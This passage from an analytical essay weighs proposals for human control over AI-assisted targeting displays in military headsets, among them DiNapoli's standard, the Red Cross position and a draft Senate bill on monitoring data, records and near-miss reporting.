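In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, proposes a standard for the US Defense Department rather than a set of levels. The department would require meaningful human control whenever AI helps to develop, select or engage targets, and would stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop. Including target development matters for displays because DiNapoli sees a regulatory gap at that stage, where software can find and describe a target long before any weapon is involved.

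His first complaint is that people can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, for example, describes a human in the loop as someone who initiates actions, whereas most people use the term for someone who approves them. A soldier who approves a target on a headset is therefore in the loop in the common sense of the term, but not in the doctrine's.

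Second, he complains that the loop sets no standard for what the person contributes. He cites C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A person authorises it to fire, but has so little time that some critics regard them as out of the loop.

He also objects that the loop draws attention away from designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused after steering control passed from one station to another by mistake. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Madeleine Elish, a researcher whom DiNapoli cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a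 car absorbs the impact of a crash.

A rifleman whose headset labels a farmer "enemy" could end up in the same position. DiNapoli's approach would bring the engineer who set the cut-off into the inquiry. But an army could then cite careful work by its engineers and lawyers as evidence of control, even if the soldier had two seconds and one blurred picture. Soldiers should therefore still get the time and information they need, even when there is control at the design stage.

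DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in practice, but in a disjointed way. That may make his standard easier for the department to accept. It also means adopting the phrase might change little unless the department specifies what a soldier must be able to see, check and stop.

### The Red Cross on machines and advice

The International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes more sharply between weapons and advice. A News reports that after the Review Conference, the Committee again urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would thus forbid a display from passing a person as a target to a weapon that fires unless someone objects.

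For software that advises, the organisation recommends what it calls a human-centred approach, in which programs may inform people but people make the judgements that the law requires. Kathleen Lawand, then head of its arms unit, said in a 2018 statement that DiNapoli quotes, "Decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans." The organisation has also suggested that armies could use some of the time AI saves to think, instead of using all of it to attack sooner.

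This approach does not rule out any of the first five display levels, but it affects how a designer should build them. The label "enemy" is close to a legal verdict, whereas "long object, possibly a rifle" leaves that verdict to the soldier. Similarly, a recommender could list the reasons for and against an attack without placing "shoot" at the top. A trial with planted errors could measure whether soldiers decide more carefully with the cautious wording.

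The table applies the three proposals to the six levels. None of the proposals uses this scale, so the entries are inferences.

| Display level | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Red Cross | DiNapoli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Filter | Allowed | Allowed if the soldier can still find out what the law requires | Allowed if the designers have controlled what it hides |
| Mark | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the soldier can identify the person |
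| Label | Allowed | Allowed as information, not as a verdict | Not allowed if the soldier simply fires at whatever is red |
| Recommend | A list is allowed, but a single proposal needs an exception | Allowed if a person makes the legal judgement | Not allowed if approval is a formality |
| Hand over | Allowed for a target the soldier chose, otherwise only by exception | Not allowed if the weapon itself selects people to attack | Depends on control over the whole system |

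The limits in Amoroso and Tamburrini's column are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a program offers one target or several. But they allow the labelling goggles without any condition. The limits in DiNapoli's column cover the goggles, but someone must judge how a soldier really uses a display.

### Interfaces, training and records

Some proposals regulate supervision, record-keeping and incident reporting without specifying how much control operators must have over the display. On 10 June 2026 the US Senate's Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that largely follows a text by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that operators receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. The Pentagon would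 keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store would hold reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI. It would permit all six display levels, but the requirements would be harder to meet at some of them. Adequate monitoring data would have to list what a filter hid. They would also have to include the score, cut-off and sensor for a label, and the weights for a ranked list, so that an investigator could find out why the gunman on the roof disappeared from the display in the afternoon. Whether goggles without a weapon count as a covered system would depend on the definitions in the final law.

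Near-miss reports could be the most valuable part. When a soldier notices that a man labelled "enemy" is carrying a hoe and holds fire, nobody gets hurt and normally nobody opens an inquiry. If squads reported such cases, engineers could learn of an error before it killed someone. Soldiers will report them only if reporting is easy and does not get them into trouble, so a single button that saves the last 30 seconds would work better than a form.

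The bill also gives the Pentagon's test office the job of checking that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. That office supplied much of the public evidence on IVAS. The Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, so it seems unlikely that it could do more testing. The bill was still unfinished on 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Disputes over spending and Iran were delaying agreement, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

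The June memorandum ordered a curriculum within 120 days to teach national security staff about the capabilities and limits of AI. Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests that a short general course could backfire. A course for headset users should therefore have soldiers practise catching the errors of the particular display they will wear, such as misidentifying shepherds at dusk.

### What limits could cost

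Soldiers have good reason to fear rules that slow them down. If two riflemen see each other at the same moment and only one has to make a radio call, the other shoots first. The new targeting doctrine applies this argument to whole armies, warning that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems.

But many of the proposed limits, such as keeping records, barring a filter from hiding hospitals and changing "enemy" to "armed", would not delay a shot in a firefight. Where a limit does add seconds, the display may already have saved that time. In the C5ISR Center's densest scenes at long range, an accurate symbol saved soldiers an average of 28 seconds, more than a 20-second call would take. However, those soldiers were not under fire, and an enemy with the same display and no such rule would still be faster. A sensible rule would therefore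 require the call for a figure standing behind a wall but waive it for one raising a rifle.

A ban on labels or recommendations could also lead to the deaths of civilians whom the software would have saved. The White House memorandum claims that AI can help minimise harm to civilians, which is plausible for some tasks. For example, a tired soldier may shoot at a hot shape that a detector would have recognised as a child. If soldiers in a fair test shoot fewer civilians with the display than without it, that is a strong argument for allowing it.

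Even so, an average can hide a group that the display harms. Suppose soldiers meet 80 farmers without weapons and 20 armed shepherds, all civilians:

| | Farmers shot | Shepherds shot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 5% of 80 = 4 | 10% of 20 = 2 | 6 |
| With labels | 1% of 80 = 0.8 | 20% of 20 = 4 | 4.8 |

The labels save about one life overall but double the danger to shepherds. The law protects each civilian separately, and a shepherd's family will not accept fewer deaths overall as a justification for his. The army could keep the "unarmed" labels and show only a mark on anyone carrying a long object, which would preserve the gain for farmers and might remove the extra risk to shepherds.

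Labels that warn against shooting should generally have looser limits than labels that encourage it, because wrongly labeling someone a child usually does less harm than wrongly labeling someone an enemy. The difference shrinks if fighters learn to trigger the warning, for example by carrying something the detector associates with medics, because soldiers who relied on the label would then let them come close. Protective labels therefore also need testing against deception, but their errors are not a reason to leave them out.

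### Decisions made in advance

Some defenders of greater automation reply that humans do not have to decide at the last second. A commander can decide beforehand what a system may attack, in which area and for how long, and the software then carries out that decision. James Baker, whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a human is always in the loop in some way, because people write the code and choose to use it. People already accept this to some degree, since they do not expect a gunner to judge each mortar round in flight. A commander with a map and an hour to think may also set better limits than a frightened soldier would.

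The Red Cross proposes limits on duration and area for the autonomous weapons it would still permit. Duration matters because a decision made in advance is sound only while the facts behind it remain true. Suppose a commander checks that an orchard contains no civilians and authorises attacks on armed men there. If civilians enter at random, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one has arrived is about 8% after five minutes and 63% after an hour. An authorisation that lasts five minutes can therefore reflect the commander's judgement fairly well, but one that lasts all afternoon mostly relies on out-of-date information.

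Limits set in advance also can't account for a surrender unless the software can recognise one, so in an attack on people, someone still has to watch and be able to stop the attack until the shot is fired.

### Checking compliance

Critics of limits on displays can also point out that nobody outside an army can verify compliance. An inspector can count missiles, but goggles that only mark people look the same as goggles that also label them, and a software update can add or remove the labels in minutes. A state that follows the rules might face one that turns the labels back on after inspectors leave.

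This is a serious objection to a treaty that depends on inspection, but much of the law of war doesn't depend on it. Neither the convention's protocol on blinding lasers nor the rule against attacking civilians has inspectors. States also have a reason to limit bad displays themselves, since wrong labels can get their own troops killed. An army that believes a labelling display makes its soldiers worse at telling friend from foe loses nothing by giving it up, even if other armies keep theirs.

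Checking is much easier within a single army. A computer can calculate a digital fingerprint of each approved version of the software, and the headset can be set to run only those versions. The army then knows which version a soldier was wearing and, from the tests, how soldiers behave with it. Recording is also practical. Compressed video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so an ordinary memory card can hold the 27 gigabytes from a 12-hour patrol, along with every mark and label. The army would have to encrypt the recordings, because the enemy could otherwise learn from a captured headset where the squad had been.

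The remaining difficulty is access to records. In the dispute over Lavender, for example, the Israeli military has published no records of its officers' reviews. A law that requires records therefore needs to name someone outside the chain of command who may read them, such as a court or a parliamentary committee with security clearance. The draft Senate bill would create the records and the store of incidents, but unless inspectors, judges or legislators can read them, the people who bought a display will also decide whether it caused a wrongful killing.
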